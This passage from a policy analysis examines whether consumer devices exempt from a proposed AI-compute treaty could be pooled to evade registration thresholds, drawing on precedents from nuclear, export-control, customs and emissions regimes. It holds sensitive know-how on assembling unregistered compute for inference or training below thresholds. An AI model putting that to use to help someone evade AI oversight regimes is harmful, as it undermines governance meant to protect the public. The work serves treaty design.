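The usual comparison is with the 20 million H100-equivalents, often given as 20 million AI chips, in the world's data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten use this number. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Between 12 and 16 million of those were probably running, since new chips take three to six months to install. Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's as 1,979 trillion operations a second. Dividing the phone's 40 trillion by that number also gives 0.02, so the two totals are in the same unit.

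The 20 million figure is also nearly a year old. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. The stock tripled in 2025, growing by about 13 million. If 2.5 times as much is added in 2026, the total will be a little over 50 million by the end of the year. Figures from July in Liang (2026), *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, imply 44 million, though this may be too high because they appear to include sites still under construction.

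On paper, the exempt pool was more than twice the size of the data-centre stock a year ago and is about equal to it now. One per cent of the pool would be 500,000 H100-equivalents, more than 30,000 times the largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty would allow without registration.

### From rated speed to usable capacity

Six things reduce how much computing an evader could get from these devices. Some don't have enough memory to hold a useful model. Slow memory keeps the others from reaching their rated speed. Devices also slow down when they get hot, and at any given time they may be running on battery or in use by their owners. The owners must also agree to let their devices be used.

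The table gives estimates of how much capacity remains after the first five, for a model of 8 billion parameters at 4 bits. Most of the ranges are judgements, because nobody has measured these quantities across a whole class of device.

| | Recent phones | Gaming PCs | Consoles | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: share that can hold the model | 30–80% | 70–90% | 80–100% | 20–100% |
| Bandwidth: share of rated speed reached | 1.5–40% | 2.5–40% | 8–40% | 1–40% |
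| Heat: share of that speed sustained | 30–70% | 80–100% | 90–100% | 50–100% |
| Idle time: share of the day | 30–60% | 40–80% | 80–95% | 90–95% |
| Battery: share of idle time on mains power | 50–90% | 80–100% | 100% | 10–50% |
| H100-equivalents left, before consent | 4,000 to 2.4 million | 45,000 to 2.9 million | 120,000 to 1 million | 100 to 300,000 |

The bandwidth row has the widest ranges because its values depend on the task. A phone with a TPP of 320 could in theory generate 1,250 tokens a second with this model, but it reaches only 19 (1.5%) in a single conversation and about 470 (nearly 40%) when it generates many answers at once. The low figures therefore roughly describe conversations, and the high figures roughly describe bulk generation. Multiplying all the lowest values together, or all the highest, also exaggerates the spread, so the true figure for phones is more likely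 to be in the tens or hundreds of thousands than near either end.

Consoles contribute more usable capacity than their small nominal share of the pool suggests, because they have fans, mains power and fast memory, and most sit unused for more than 20 hours a day. Cars are also idle nearly all the time, but few are plugged in for most of that time.

Data-centre chips don't reach their rated speed either, though they lose much less. They are also improving at inference faster than their speed suggests. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing speed grew only 2.6-fold. A comparison in H100-equivalents therefore overstates the inference capacity of phones and gaming cards relative to data-centre chips, and will overstate it more each year.

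Consent is the hardest of the six to estimate. The best evidence is Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins for medical research. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calls it the largest collaborative computing project so far. At its peak, during the first months of the Covid pandemic, it performed 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. That equals about 2,500 H100s working with 16-bit numbers, or 5,000 on the TPP measure if the volunteers' machines were working with 32-bit numbers. It is between 0.01% and 0.03% of the theoretical capacity of today's personal computers. PCs were slower in 2020, so the share was higher then, but probably still well under 1%, even for a popular cause during an emergency.

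Payment might attract more contributors. Templar, a network run by the company Covenant AI that rewards contributors with cryptocurrency, was the largest active network for training AI that Epoch AI found in December 2025. It achieved 9 × 10^17 operations a second, as much as 900 H100s at full speed. Payment has drawn far more hardware to Bitcoin, whose machines are worth about $30 billion, enough to build a gigawatt AI data centre. But Bitcoin's miners mostly bought their machines for the purpose and put them in warehouses. If a network paid well for exempt computing power, investors would probably fill buildings with exempt hardware too, rather than households lending out their laptops.

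If between 0.01% and 1% of owners took part, an evader could use 4 to 29,000 H100-equivalents from gaming PCs and almost zero to 24,000 from phones. These ranges are too wide to be reassuring, but even the upper end of each is about 2% of what Anthropic alone was using at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates at 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

If the evader is the maker of a device, or a government that can give the maker orders, a software update could enrol every device at once, and the owners would have to notice and object to stop it. Sony showed that such pooling is practical when it let PlayStation 3 owners contribute to Folding@home between 2007 and 2012, although those owners chose to join.

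### Many devices, each with its own small model

What a pool can do depends on how its owner divides the work. The simplest way is to give each device a complete small model and a separate request. Slow connections then hardly matter, and it makes no difference if some devices drop out.

A million phones, each running one conversation on an 8-billion-parameter model, would generate 19 million tokens a second. By rated specifications the phones equal 20,000 H100s, but about 300 H100s could generate as many tokens if each served many users at once. When generating text in bulk, the phones could match up to 7,600 H100s if they had enough memory and did not overheat.

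This is enough for work that a small model does well and that divides into independent pieces, such as translating an archive, sorting millions of messages or writing them. It also suits problems where someone can check an answer automatically. If a small model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success in 3,000. Three thousand phones could each make one attempt of 10,000 tokens in about nine minutes, but a single H100 could make all 3,000 attempts in about eight. Repeated attempts don't help if the problem is beyond the model or if nobody can tell which of the 3,000 answers is right.

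So the danger from this kind of pooling grows mainly as small models improve. The number of phones is fairly stable, but phones that can run 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts models are already on the way, and each improvement in such models makes all of those phones more useful at once.

### One large model across many devices

An evader who wants to run a model too large for any one device has to split it across several. The usual method, pipeline parallelism, gives each device a few of the model's layers. The first device runs its layers and passes the intermediate results, called activations, to the second, and so on until the last device produces a token. The process then repeats for the next token.

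Volunteers first did this at a large scale with Petals, an open-source system released in 2022. It ran BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on consumer graphics cards in different places and produced about one token a second. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect used pipeline parallelism over the internet in SYNTHETIC-2, a project to generate training data. Another company, Pluralis, trained a model of 8 billion parameters on scattered machines by shrinking the activations by a factor of up to 100. Another approach, which Epoch AI traces back to 2020, puts the different experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different devices.

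Shrinking the activations helps with a shortage of bandwidth, but it does nothing about delay. Each token has to visit every device in turn, so the time it takes is roughly:

Time per token = number of devices × delay between them + bytes read per token ÷ memory bandwidth

Kimi K2.5 needs 560 GB of memory at 4-bit precision. If each phone could spare 8 GB, 70 phones could hold the model. With a delay of 50 milliseconds between phones, which is reasonable for home connections, the network would add 3.5 seconds to each token. Reading the weights takes only about a quarter of a second, so faster phones would make almost no difference. An answer of 1,000 tokens would take about an hour.

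Desktops with a lot of memory do much better because fewer are needed to hold the model. Five machines like the DGX Spark, each in a different house, could hold the same model and produce about three tokens a second, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take a little over five minutes. If the machines were in one room, the communication delay between them would almost disappear. For this use, the memory of each device matters far more than the speed of the whole pool, which is another reason to include memory in the threshold.

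A long chain is also fragile. If each phone has a 99% chance of staying connected for an hour, the chance that all 70 do is about 50%. Researchers have developed systems that reassign the work when a device disconnects, but these need spare devices and lose time with each reassignment.

A split model can produce many more tokens per second in total than it can for one user. While the tenth phone works on one request, the ninth can work on the next, just as a car factory can finish a car every minute although each car takes a day to build. For a model of Kimi's dimensions, each phone would send the next about 14 kilobytes of activations per token. A home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second could send the activations for about 500 tokens every second. In principle, the 70 phones could therefore produce about 500 tokens a second in total, but this would require nearly 2,000 simultaneous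 requests, and the phones would run out of memory for the caches long before reaching that number.

### Generating data to train a model elsewhere

A pool can also do the inference part of training. In reinforcement learning, which developers now use to teach models to reason, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely. Only the last step needs fast connections between chips. The attempts are ordinary inference, so any machine that can hold the model can produce them.

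Prime Intellect demonstrated this in 2025 with INTELLECT-2, which Epoch AI describes as the largest decentralised run of its kind. More than 800 scattered machines generated attempts, and a separate group of machines used them to train a model of 32 billion parameters. The method is asynchronous, so a machine can keep working with a version of the model that is a few updates old, often two to five, which hides most of the delay from sending out new versions. Prime Intellect also discarded groups of attempts that the model could learn nothing from, so that the inference machines did more of the work. They used four times as much computing power as the training machines.

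That ratio creates a problem for a treaty with a registration threshold. Someone with 16 unregistered H100s could add as many as 64 H100-equivalents of exempt devices and do five times as much reinforcement learning, while keeping the training machines below the threshold. In theory, about 1,300 typical gaming PCs would supply that added capacity.

In practice, most exempt devices have too little memory to join the pool. A model of 32 billion parameters takes up 64 GB at 16 bits and about 18 GB at 4 bits, more than nearly all phones and most gaming cards can hold. At the average American download speed of 310 megabits a second, a home computer would need nearly half an hour to receive each new 16-bit version. It could easily send its attempts back, since they are only text. A smaller model would avoid both problems. The pool could also write a fixed set of training examples, which doesn't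 require any model updates.

Prime Intellect ran its next, larger project, INTELLECT-3, in a single data centre. Developers who can use a data centre normally prefer to, so the small scale of today's decentralised projects doesn't show how large they would become if a treaty ruled out data centres.

### Work that can wait

Generating training data, making independent attempts at a problem with a checkable answer, and searching a large archive can all tolerate delay. It doesn't matter whether each piece of work takes a second or an hour, as long as enough pieces finish each day.

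Slow output won't work for conversation, for controlling a machine, or for long tasks in which each step depends on the one before. Most of the work that AI agents do is of this last kind. An agent that had to write a million tokens in sequence would need about six weeks on the chain of 70 phones, but less than four days on the five desktops.

Software companies often publish a security fix some time before it reaches all their users, and an attacker can study the fix to discover the flaw. According to Bogaart and colleagues, Epoch AI's researchers recently gave this task to GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that is best at hacking, in a sealed test environment. It built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser without human help, for about $1,000 each. At typical rental prices, $1,000 buys a few hundred hours on one H100, so the task does not need a data centre. But the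 attack must be built quickly, because it stops working as users install the fix. A chain of phones would probably be too slow, but a few desktops with large memories might be fast enough.

Scattered devices can run thousands of copies of an agent that each answer a separate question, but copies that read and respond to each other's work, as members of a research team do, would spend most of their time waiting.

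### Rahman's simulation

Rahman, who works at MIRI, wrote the most detailed study of pooled hardware, which covers training on scattered clusters that each stay below 16 H100-equivalents. He assumed a well-funded developer with a little over two years to finish, ordinary home internet connections of 100 megabits a second, and a government actively looking for secret training.

Until recently, such connections would have made this hopeless, because the clusters had to exchange results after every step. Epoch AI calculates that a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years to train like this over home connections. Newer methods let each cluster work alone for many steps and then send a compressed summary of what it has learned. Rahman built a simulator to estimate how much these methods lose:

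Equivalent training = operations performed × efficiency of distributed training × allowance for model size

The efficiency is a number between 0 and 1. Compression lowers it by only about 1%, and working alone between exchanges lowers it by 2% to 10%. The main loss comes from averaging what many clusters have learned separately, which leaves 15% to 90% of the value in most runs. The allowance for model size reflects each cluster's limited memory, which tends to lead an evader to train a small model for too long when a larger one would have made better use of the same computation.

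| Training operations | Rule with this threshold | Hardware cost | Ordinary training that would give an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues' proposed ban | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | $31 million | 6 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | California's law on frontier AI | $3.8 billion | 2 × 10^25 |

The first run slightly overshoots its target, so its last figure is higher than its first. Rahman concludes that a developer could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold while staying below every proposed threshold for registering hardware. The last column makes this less alarming at the top of the range, because the third run costs more than 120 times as much as the second but gives a model only as good as one with about three times the training. The result is most worrying at the bottom of the range, since many companies and some individuals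 could afford $1.6 million.

Rahman's estimates are also most reliable for the smallest training runs. The largest real run of this type, Covenant-72B, had 73 billion parameters and used about 5 × 10^23 operations, half of his smallest target. He based his efficiency estimates mainly on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated by a factor of 10 to 300 in size and up to 250 in the number of copies. With more cautious assumptions, the largest runs lose about half their value. He considers the basic finding robust but the exact numbers above 10^26 operations very uncertain. He also assumes that the evader has enough good training text, but there may not be enough at that scale. However, Covenant-72B went better than the simulator predicted, and the methods are still improving.

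Epoch AI used a simpler calculation and got a similar answer. In one set of experiments, dividing a training run among eight groups of machines wasted about a third of the computation, and extending that trend to 10,000 groups suggests a sixfold loss. Epoch AI agrees that decentralised training at the frontier is technically feasible, but doubts that anyone will gather enough hardware for it this decade. The largest decentralised runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs have grown fivefold a year. At those rates, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Judging by Folding@home and Bitcoin, networks could expand 30- to 3,000-fold before they run out of participants. Rahman's evader doesn't need to recruit participants, because Rahman assumes that one developer buys all the hardware.

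All the machines in Rahman's simulation are data-centre chips, in clusters worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, so his findings do not apply directly to phones and cars. Replacing one cluster of 16 H100s would take about 800 phones running at their rated speed, and the loss from averaging grows with the number of participants. Memory is a worse obstacle. If training needs about 14 bytes per parameter, a phone with 8 GB to spare can train a model of only about 600 million parameters, and a car with 64 GB one of fewer than 5 billion. Many phones also upload at about 10 megabits a second. When Rahman cut the internet speed to that level, the cost of the 10^25 run rose from $31 million to $2.8 billion.

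Part of the finding does carry over. It shows that slow connections between machines no longer protect a threshold by themselves, and inference needs those connections much less than training does. Limited memory also pushes Rahman's evader towards small models trained for a very long time. The simulator counts this as waste, but Rahman points out that developers often do it on purpose, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Such a model also fits on a gaming PC or a phone, so somebody could train one on unregistered clusters and run it on exempt devices without ever using a registered data centre.

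### Which classes an evader could use

The order of the classes by usable capacity is almost the reverse of their order on paper.

| Rank | Class | Who could command it | Usable H100-equivalents | Largest practical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Desktops and small servers bought for the purpose | Anyone with money | about 27–85 for each $1 million | A trillion parameters or more on linked AI desktops |
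| 2 | Vehicles | The maker | 100 to 300,000 now; over a million if makers fit faster computers | Small |
| 3 | Consoles | The maker | 120,000 to 1 million | Small |
| 4 | Other people's gaming PCs | A volunteer or paid network | 4 to 29,000 | Small, or large but slow |
| 5 | Phones | An app with willing users | under 1 to 24,000 | Small |
| 6 | Ordinary laptops | A volunteer or paid network | Probably fewer than from phones | Small |

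Desktops and small servers come first because the buyer needs no one else's consent and can run them day and night in one room. A million dollars buys about 32 H100s, or 212 DGX Sparks with nearly the same total speed and ten times the memory. It might also buy 200 gaming PCs with RTX 5090 cards, at perhaps $5,000 each, which would have the speed of about 85 H100s. If all these machines were exempt, an evader would save money by avoiding the regulated chips. The gaming PCs would need at least 115 kilowatts, but many ordinary commercial buildings also use that much.

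Vehicles rank second because of the hardware their makers may install in future. Today's consoles have more usable capacity than today's cars, and their makers have as much control over them, but no console maker is known to be planning to sell that capacity. Elon Musk has proposed selling the capacity of Tesla's cars. If a million of them each carried a kilowatt of hardware as efficient as Nvidia's DGX Station, together they would match the speed of more than 1.2 million H100s. His AI company was using about 615,000 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Cars and consoles would be at the bottom of the table for anyone other than their makers, because locked software makes them nearly useless to others.

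Gaming PCs are better suited to pooling than phones because they can run continuously, and the best of them can hold a model with 30 billion parameters. Phones have by far the most capacity in theory, but heat, battery limits and slow memory make most of it unusable, and each owner would have to agree to join a pool. A drafter can therefore exempt phones generously at little risk, as long as Apple and Google keep pooling apps off them. The exemption for desktops and small servers needs much more care, although it covers far fewer machines.

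## How exemptions have held up in other fields

Governments have exempted small items from larger controls many times, and they have often found that individually harmless items add up to a problem. The exemptions for nuclear material under international inspection and for small boilers in the EU's carbon market have stayed small. But the US exemptions that let ordinary computers be exported without a licence and low-value parcels be imported without customs duty grew until they defeated the rules they belonged to. None of these cases closely matches AI hardware, so each comparison needs checking before a drafter relies on it.

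### Nuclear material

Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) track their plutonium, uranium and thorium so that it would notice if any went missing. These accounts and inspections, known as safeguards, would be a nuisance for a laboratory with a few grams. *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the IAEA's model for safeguards agreements, dates from the early 1970s and lets a country ask for exemptions.

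Some exemptions depend on use. A country can exempt gram quantities of plutonium or enriched uranium inside measuring instruments, or recoverable material that a factory is using for something non-nuclear, such as alloys or ceramics. A country can also exempt other material in small amounts, up to a ceiling for the whole country:

| Material | Most that one country can have exempt at any time |
|---|---|
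| Plutonium and enriched uranium | 1 kg in total, after weighting |
| Natural uranium, and depleted uranium above 0.5% enrichment | 10 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium at or below 0.5% enrichment | 20 tonnes |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

Plutonium counts towards the one-kilogram ceiling at its full weight. Enriched uranium counts according to its enrichment, which is the share of it that consists of the isotope uranium-235:

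At 20% enrichment or more: counted weight = actual weight × enrichment

Below 20%: counted weight = actual weight × 5 × enrichment²

A country could therefore exempt 1.1 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, a level suitable for a bomb, or 5 kg at 20%, or 80 kg at the 5% typical of power-station fuel. The two formulas give the same result at 20%, so enriching to just under that level doesn't produce a jump in the allowance. For planning purposes, the IAEA assumes that a first bomb takes about 8 kg of plutonium, so a country that used its whole allowance for plutonium could exempt about an eighth of that amount.

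The IAEA knows what it has exempted because each exemption starts with a request. In the United States, only the federal government can make that request, under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulation *IAEA Nuclear Material Exemptions and Terminations*. Safeguards apply again if a country wants to process or store exempt material together with safeguarded material, because the exempt material could then do more harm.

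Later agreements closed some gaps. The *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* and other EU countries without nuclear weapons requires governments to report the quantities, uses and locations of material exempted under the ceiling. It also addresses the splitting of imports to stay under a reporting threshold. Governments must report any import of more than 10 tonnes of uranium for non-nuclear purposes, as well as smaller imports that add up to more than 10 tonnes in a year. The protocol published by the UK government (2024) applies the same annual total to exports of uranium ore concentrate and similar material to any one country.

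A broader exemption for whole countries worked less well. In 1971, the IAEA began offering a "small quantities protocol" to countries with little or no nuclear material (IAEA, 2011). The protocol suspended most of the detailed rules until the country exceeded certain limits or had material in a nuclear facility. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2024) identifies those limits as the same national ceilings. But the original version also suspended the country's initial report of its material and most inspections, so the agency largely had to trust the country's claim to be below the limits. In 2005, the IAEA's board stopped offering that version and introduced a new one that restored both requirements.

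No country is known to have built a weapon from exempt material. A computing exemption might not do as well, mainly because AI algorithms now improve threefold a year, while a kilogram of plutonium is no more useful than it was in 1971. If plutonium improved at that rate, the one-kilogram ceiling would have to fall to about four grams within five years to give the same protection.

It would also be hard to choose a national ceiling for phones. Exempt devices already have about as much computing power on paper as the world's data centres, so the national ceilings would have to add up to tens of millions of H100-equivalents from the start. An evader's few thousand would be too few to notice. A ceiling makes more sense for scarce equipment whose owners officials can identify, which could be true of small servers.

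### Supercomputers

In the 1990s, American companies needed a licence to sell computers above a certain speed to buyers in China, Russia or India. Slower computers were exempt. The rules measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a forerunner of total processing performance.

In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) set out three premises for export controls on fast computers. There must be important military problems that people cannot solve properly without such computers. Some country of concern must have the skill to use the machines for those problems. And the machines must have features that make them controllable. A threshold is worth having only if all three premises are true.

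An earlier study, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart's *Building on the Basics* (1995), found that officials could not effectively control exports of some computers at all. According to a later summary by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the study found that controlling machines below 7,000 MTOPS would be too expensive for government and industry, would become increasingly ineffective, and would damage the credibility of export controls in general. Important military programmes used machines of about 7,000 MTOPS and of 10,000 or more, so a threshold within a narrow range could still be both enforceable and useful.

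That range did not last. The table shows the threshold for civilian buyers in the group of countries that included China and Russia.

| Date | Speed above which an exporter needed a licence |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| Just before August 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

The last two figures come from the GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). The threshold rose 27-fold over six years, doubling about every 15 months.

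The GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) describes how officials set the August 2000 threshold for computer exports. Industry told them which processors it expected to sell within six months. A computer with eight of them would reach 26,000 MTOPS and be widely available by early 2001, so the government set the threshold slightly higher, at 28,000. Officials started from what companies were about to sell, and the harm a buyer could do was secondary. A study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had listed 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, including 47 that ran on machines between the old threshold and the new one. The president's report to Congress mentioned 22.

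Officials justified these increases by saying that the faster machines had become "widely available" or "uncontrollable". In testimony that year, the GAO complained that neither term was clearly defined in law or regulation, so it could not assess the justification for the 1999 increase.

Raising the thresholds by a formula tied to the market would have produced much the same numbers as those adopted, with less argument, but it would not have helped with clusters. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and recommended indexing, though the appendix did not represent the main panel's views.

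By May 1999 people had linked ordinary computers into clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the threshold the government announced over a year later. If their speeds are simply added together, about 20 of the fastest mass-market processors of 2000 would reach that speed. The GAO's 2000 report includes a photograph of such a cluster at a research centre in India, one of the countries the threshold was meant to restrict. Another Indian facility, which was on the US list of buyers that might help develop weapons of mass destruction, was advertising its own cluster design.

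The GAO concluded that the export control system was ineffective because it controlled individual machines, which could be linked into clusters. The Commerce and Defense Departments generally agreed about clustering but rejected the GAO's call for a new expert panel. The speed measure was also out of date, because it depended mainly on a processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly the machine could fetch data from memory. A Commerce Department committee had examined three replacements, but none of them dealt with clusters. According to the GAO's *Export Controls* (2001), the president's own report had acknowledged by January 2001 that clustering would spread computing power to other countries, but the threshold was still raised.

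The government argued in its defence that a weapons programme needs much more than a fast computer, and that most of the countries concerned lacked the expertise. Scientists at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, partly supported this, telling the GAO that a cluster was easier to build than to run, because without a manufacturer's software its owners had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. But they also said that people in China and India had the expertise to build one. Researchers for the study that the president's reports relied on had asked the government which countries could use such computers for which purposes, and received few answers.

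This is the closest precedent for an inference limit, though an inference limit would be harder to defend. Slow connections between ordinary computers hindered many military simulations, but they matter much less for inference. Manufacturers' software for linking desktops also now removes much of the labour that the Los Alamos scientists described.

In another respect, a treaty would have an advantage over export controls, because governments that join could inspect assembled clusters inside their own borders. Export officials saw one machine at a time as it left the country and had no authority over what the buyer did with a hundred of them. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counted clusters of workstations or personal computers as high-performance computers, but an exporter shipping a single workstation had no cluster to license.

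### The PlayStation cluster

The US Air Force later built a well-known supercomputer from consumer devices. Its Condor Cluster, which opened in December 2010, contained 1,760 PlayStation 3 consoles, according to *AFRL to hold ribbon cutting for Condor supercomputer* (Littell, 2010). Another Air Force article, *PlayStation 3 supercomputer can read correct input* (Graham, 2010), gives the number as 1,716. The cluster also had 168 graphics processors and 84 servers that directed the work.

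Popular Science's *Air Force Unveils Fastest Defense Supercomputer, Made of 1,760 PlayStation 3s* (2010) reported that the cluster ran 500 trillion operations a second and cost about $2 million. It was then the fastest interactive computer in the US Defense Department. The Air Force estimated that it cost 5–10% as much as an equivalent conventional system and used a tenth of the power. If those were 32-bit operations, as seems likely for these chips, the cluster's total processing performance was 16,000, almost exactly that of one H100, a chip that went on sale 12 years later.

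Condor shows that a consumer product can be much cheaper than the professional equipment it replaces, though it was legal and had nothing to do with evasion. Console makers often sell the hardware cheaply because they earn money from games. If a limit exempted consoles, evaders would benefit from those low prices.

Sony could also prevent people from building more PlayStation 3 clusters. As GamesRadar's *US Air Force builds super-computer out of PS3s* explained, the engineers had to get an older version of the console directly from Sony, because owners could not install Linux on the newer, slimmer one. In 2010 a Sony software update removed the option from older consoles too. The decision had nothing to do with arms control, but it made the console much less useful for clusters without changing its speed.

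### Cheap parcels

The US customs exemption began as a way to save officials' time. The Congressional Research Service's *Imports and the Section 321 (De Minimis) Exemption* (2025) traces it to 1938, when Congress let customs officers admit goods worth up to $1 free of duty if collecting the duty would cost more than it raised. Officers could refuse the exemption. During the hearings, a congressman asked about a man who brought English china home from Canada. The Treasury's lawyer replied that an officer would charge duty if he thought the man was crossing every day to sell china, and that officers kept card indexes to help them decide.

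In the early 1950s Congress considered a higher limit for duty-free imports and rejected it, because American shops and manufacturers feared that foreign mail-order companies would ship directly to customers. Congress raised the limit to $5 in 1978 and $200 in 1993. In 1993 it also turned the maximum exemption into a minimum, so the Treasury could no longer choose a lower general limit. A 2015 law raised the limit to $800, which customs officers began to apply in March 2016, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Notification of the increase in the De Minimis value* (2016). Adjusted for inflation, the original $1 limit would have been less than $17 by then.

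Exempt shipments rose from 153 million in 2015 to more than a billion in 2023. Their average value was $54, so the old $200 limit would probably have exempted most of them too. The limit applied to each buyer's imports, and any number of buyers could use the exemption.

The law had two rules against splitting imports to stay under the exemption's limit. One added together everything a person imported in a day, and the other denied the exemption to anyone who split a single order into several shipments. Neither stopped the growth in exempt shipments, because officials didn't add up what each seller sent, and online shops were sending parcels to millions of real customers, each with a separate daily allowance. Serletis, in *U.S. Section 321 Imports Surge*, found that 64% of the 2.3 billion exempt shipments in 2018–21 came from China.

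A computing treaty would have the same gap if it counted devices together only when they had the same owner. A car maker or a pooling app could use a million devices belonging to a million different owners without any owner exceeding their allowance.

Exempt parcels also needed very little paperwork. Importers could use a shipping document instead of the fuller customs entry, so officials lacked the information to tell which parcels were dangerous. Alejandro Mayorkas, then the secretary of homeland security, said in 2024 that four million parcels arrived each day under the exemption and that his department could not screen them all. He thought the exemption rested on "a false premise that low value means low risk", since a small parcel can contain illegal drugs. The EU had a similar exemption for goods worth up to €150, and an advisory group there found that it gave sellers an incentive to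 split shipments into smaller packages.

By then the exemption had powerful supporters. When the US trade representative tried to revisit the $800 limit in 2019, 130 members of the House of Representatives wrote to oppose any reduction. The United States had also urged other countries to adopt similar exemptions and written minimum values into its trade agreements.

President Trump withdrew the exemption by executive order, for goods from China and Hong Kong on 2 May 2025 and for goods from everywhere else on 29 August. By mid-December officials had collected more than $1 billion on 246 million shipments, or about $4 each (Fredly, 2025, *$1 Billion Collected Since Low-Cost Shipments Loophole Closed, CBP Says*). A consultant's study in 1948 had put the cost of handling one postal import at $1.59, or roughly $20 in today's money, so the exemption made sense when imports were processed with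 paper forms, but that reason may no longer apply.

An importer of car parts sued over President Trump's suspension of the de minimis exemption from tariffs. BNN Bloomberg's *Trump allowed to suspend de minimis exemption, U.S. court rules* (2026) reported in August that the trade court had upheld the suspension. Law360's *Trade Court Fine With Trump Ending De Minimis Tariff Break* noted that the president had relied on a law which, according to the Supreme Court, did not authorise tariffs. Bu (2026), writing for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, explained that the trade court reconciled the two decisions by holding that ending an exemption takes away a privilege rather than creating a new tax. Congress had meanwhile voted to abolish the exemption permanently, but only from 2027, to give businesses time to prepare.

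The withdrawal came more than nine years after the increase to $800, and it required a president willing to use emergency powers. Under a treaty, no one would be able to act alone in that way. The court's reasoning is still useful to drafters, who could state from the start that an exemption is a privilege governments may end for new products.

Parcels are easier to control than devices in one way, because each parcel passes through customs, where an official can stop it. No official sees a phone again after it reaches its owner. Exempt computers also accumulate, since last year's are still running and can be pooled with new ones, whereas past exempt parcels don't make new ones more dangerous. But a few companies make most of the world's phones, while anyone can send a parcel, so a government could count phones at the factory more easily than it could count parcels by sender.

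### Boilers and generators

The EU Emissions Trading System requires large industrial sites to surrender an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Directive 2003/87/EC generally covers sites that burn fuel if all their boilers, furnaces, turbines and engines have a combined heat input above 20 megawatts. Operators leave units below 3 megawatts out of this total, but if the remaining units exceed 20 megawatts, they must account for emissions from the small units as well.

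For example, in a factory with six 4-megawatt boilers and five 2-megawatt heaters, only the boilers count. Their 24 megawatts are enough for the system to cover all 11 units. A factory with twelve 2-megawatt heaters also has 24 megawatts in total, but none of it counts, so the system doesn't cover the factory.

An operator could run a hundred small heaters and never reach the threshold, but there is usually little reason to, because they tend to cost more and take up more room than a few large boilers. With computers, however, a million dollars buys more speed in gaming PCs than in H100s, so a rule that exempted small units would encourage people to buy them.

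The cut-off would also need to be a much smaller share of the threshold. The 3 MW cut-off is 15% of the 20 MW threshold. The same proportion of MIRI's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would exclude any device below 2.4 H100-equivalents from the count, so an inspector would have to ignore every individual H100 in the building. To include a room full of DGX Sparks, the cut-off would have to be below an eighth of an H100.

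The rule that adds units together is a better model than the rule that ignores small ones. It applies based on what is at the site, regardless of what the operator calls it, and it has brought some data centres into the system because of their backup diesel generators. It would work equally well against a company that filled a room with small servers, but it would not cover devices scattered across a city. An operator cannot spread boilers across a thousand addresses because they have to be near the factory they heat, but computers can share work over the internet.

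Governments may also exempt sites with between 20 and 35 megawatts of heat input if they emit less than 25,000 tonnes a year and other measures achieve a similar reduction in emissions. These sites still have to monitor their emissions, and they return to the system if they reach 25,000 tonnes.

The EU's second emissions trading system, due to start in 2028, will cover cars and household boilers by making fuel suppliers buy allowances for the petrol, diesel and gas they sell. The EU has never tried to count individual cars or boilers for emissions trading. There are far fewer suppliers than drivers, and suppliers already keep sales records for tax. The equivalent for small devices would be to put legal obligations on chip makers rather than device owners.

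### Why two held and two failed

| Exemption | What officials add together | What they know about exempt items | How the items changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Everything exempt in the country | Quantity, use and location, under the newer protocols | Not at all | Held |
| Boilers | Units of at least 3 megawatts at one site | Emissions, for sites with an opt-out | Very little | Held |
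| Computers | The processors in one machine | Almost nothing after export | The threshold doubled every 15 months | Failed |
| Parcels | One buyer's imports in a day | A shipping document | Shipments rose more than sixfold in eight years | Failed, then withdrawn |

Four cases are too few to prove which feature mattered most, especially since the two exemptions that succeeded share several. In both, officials total the small items across a whole site or country, and the items are no more powerful than they were decades ago.

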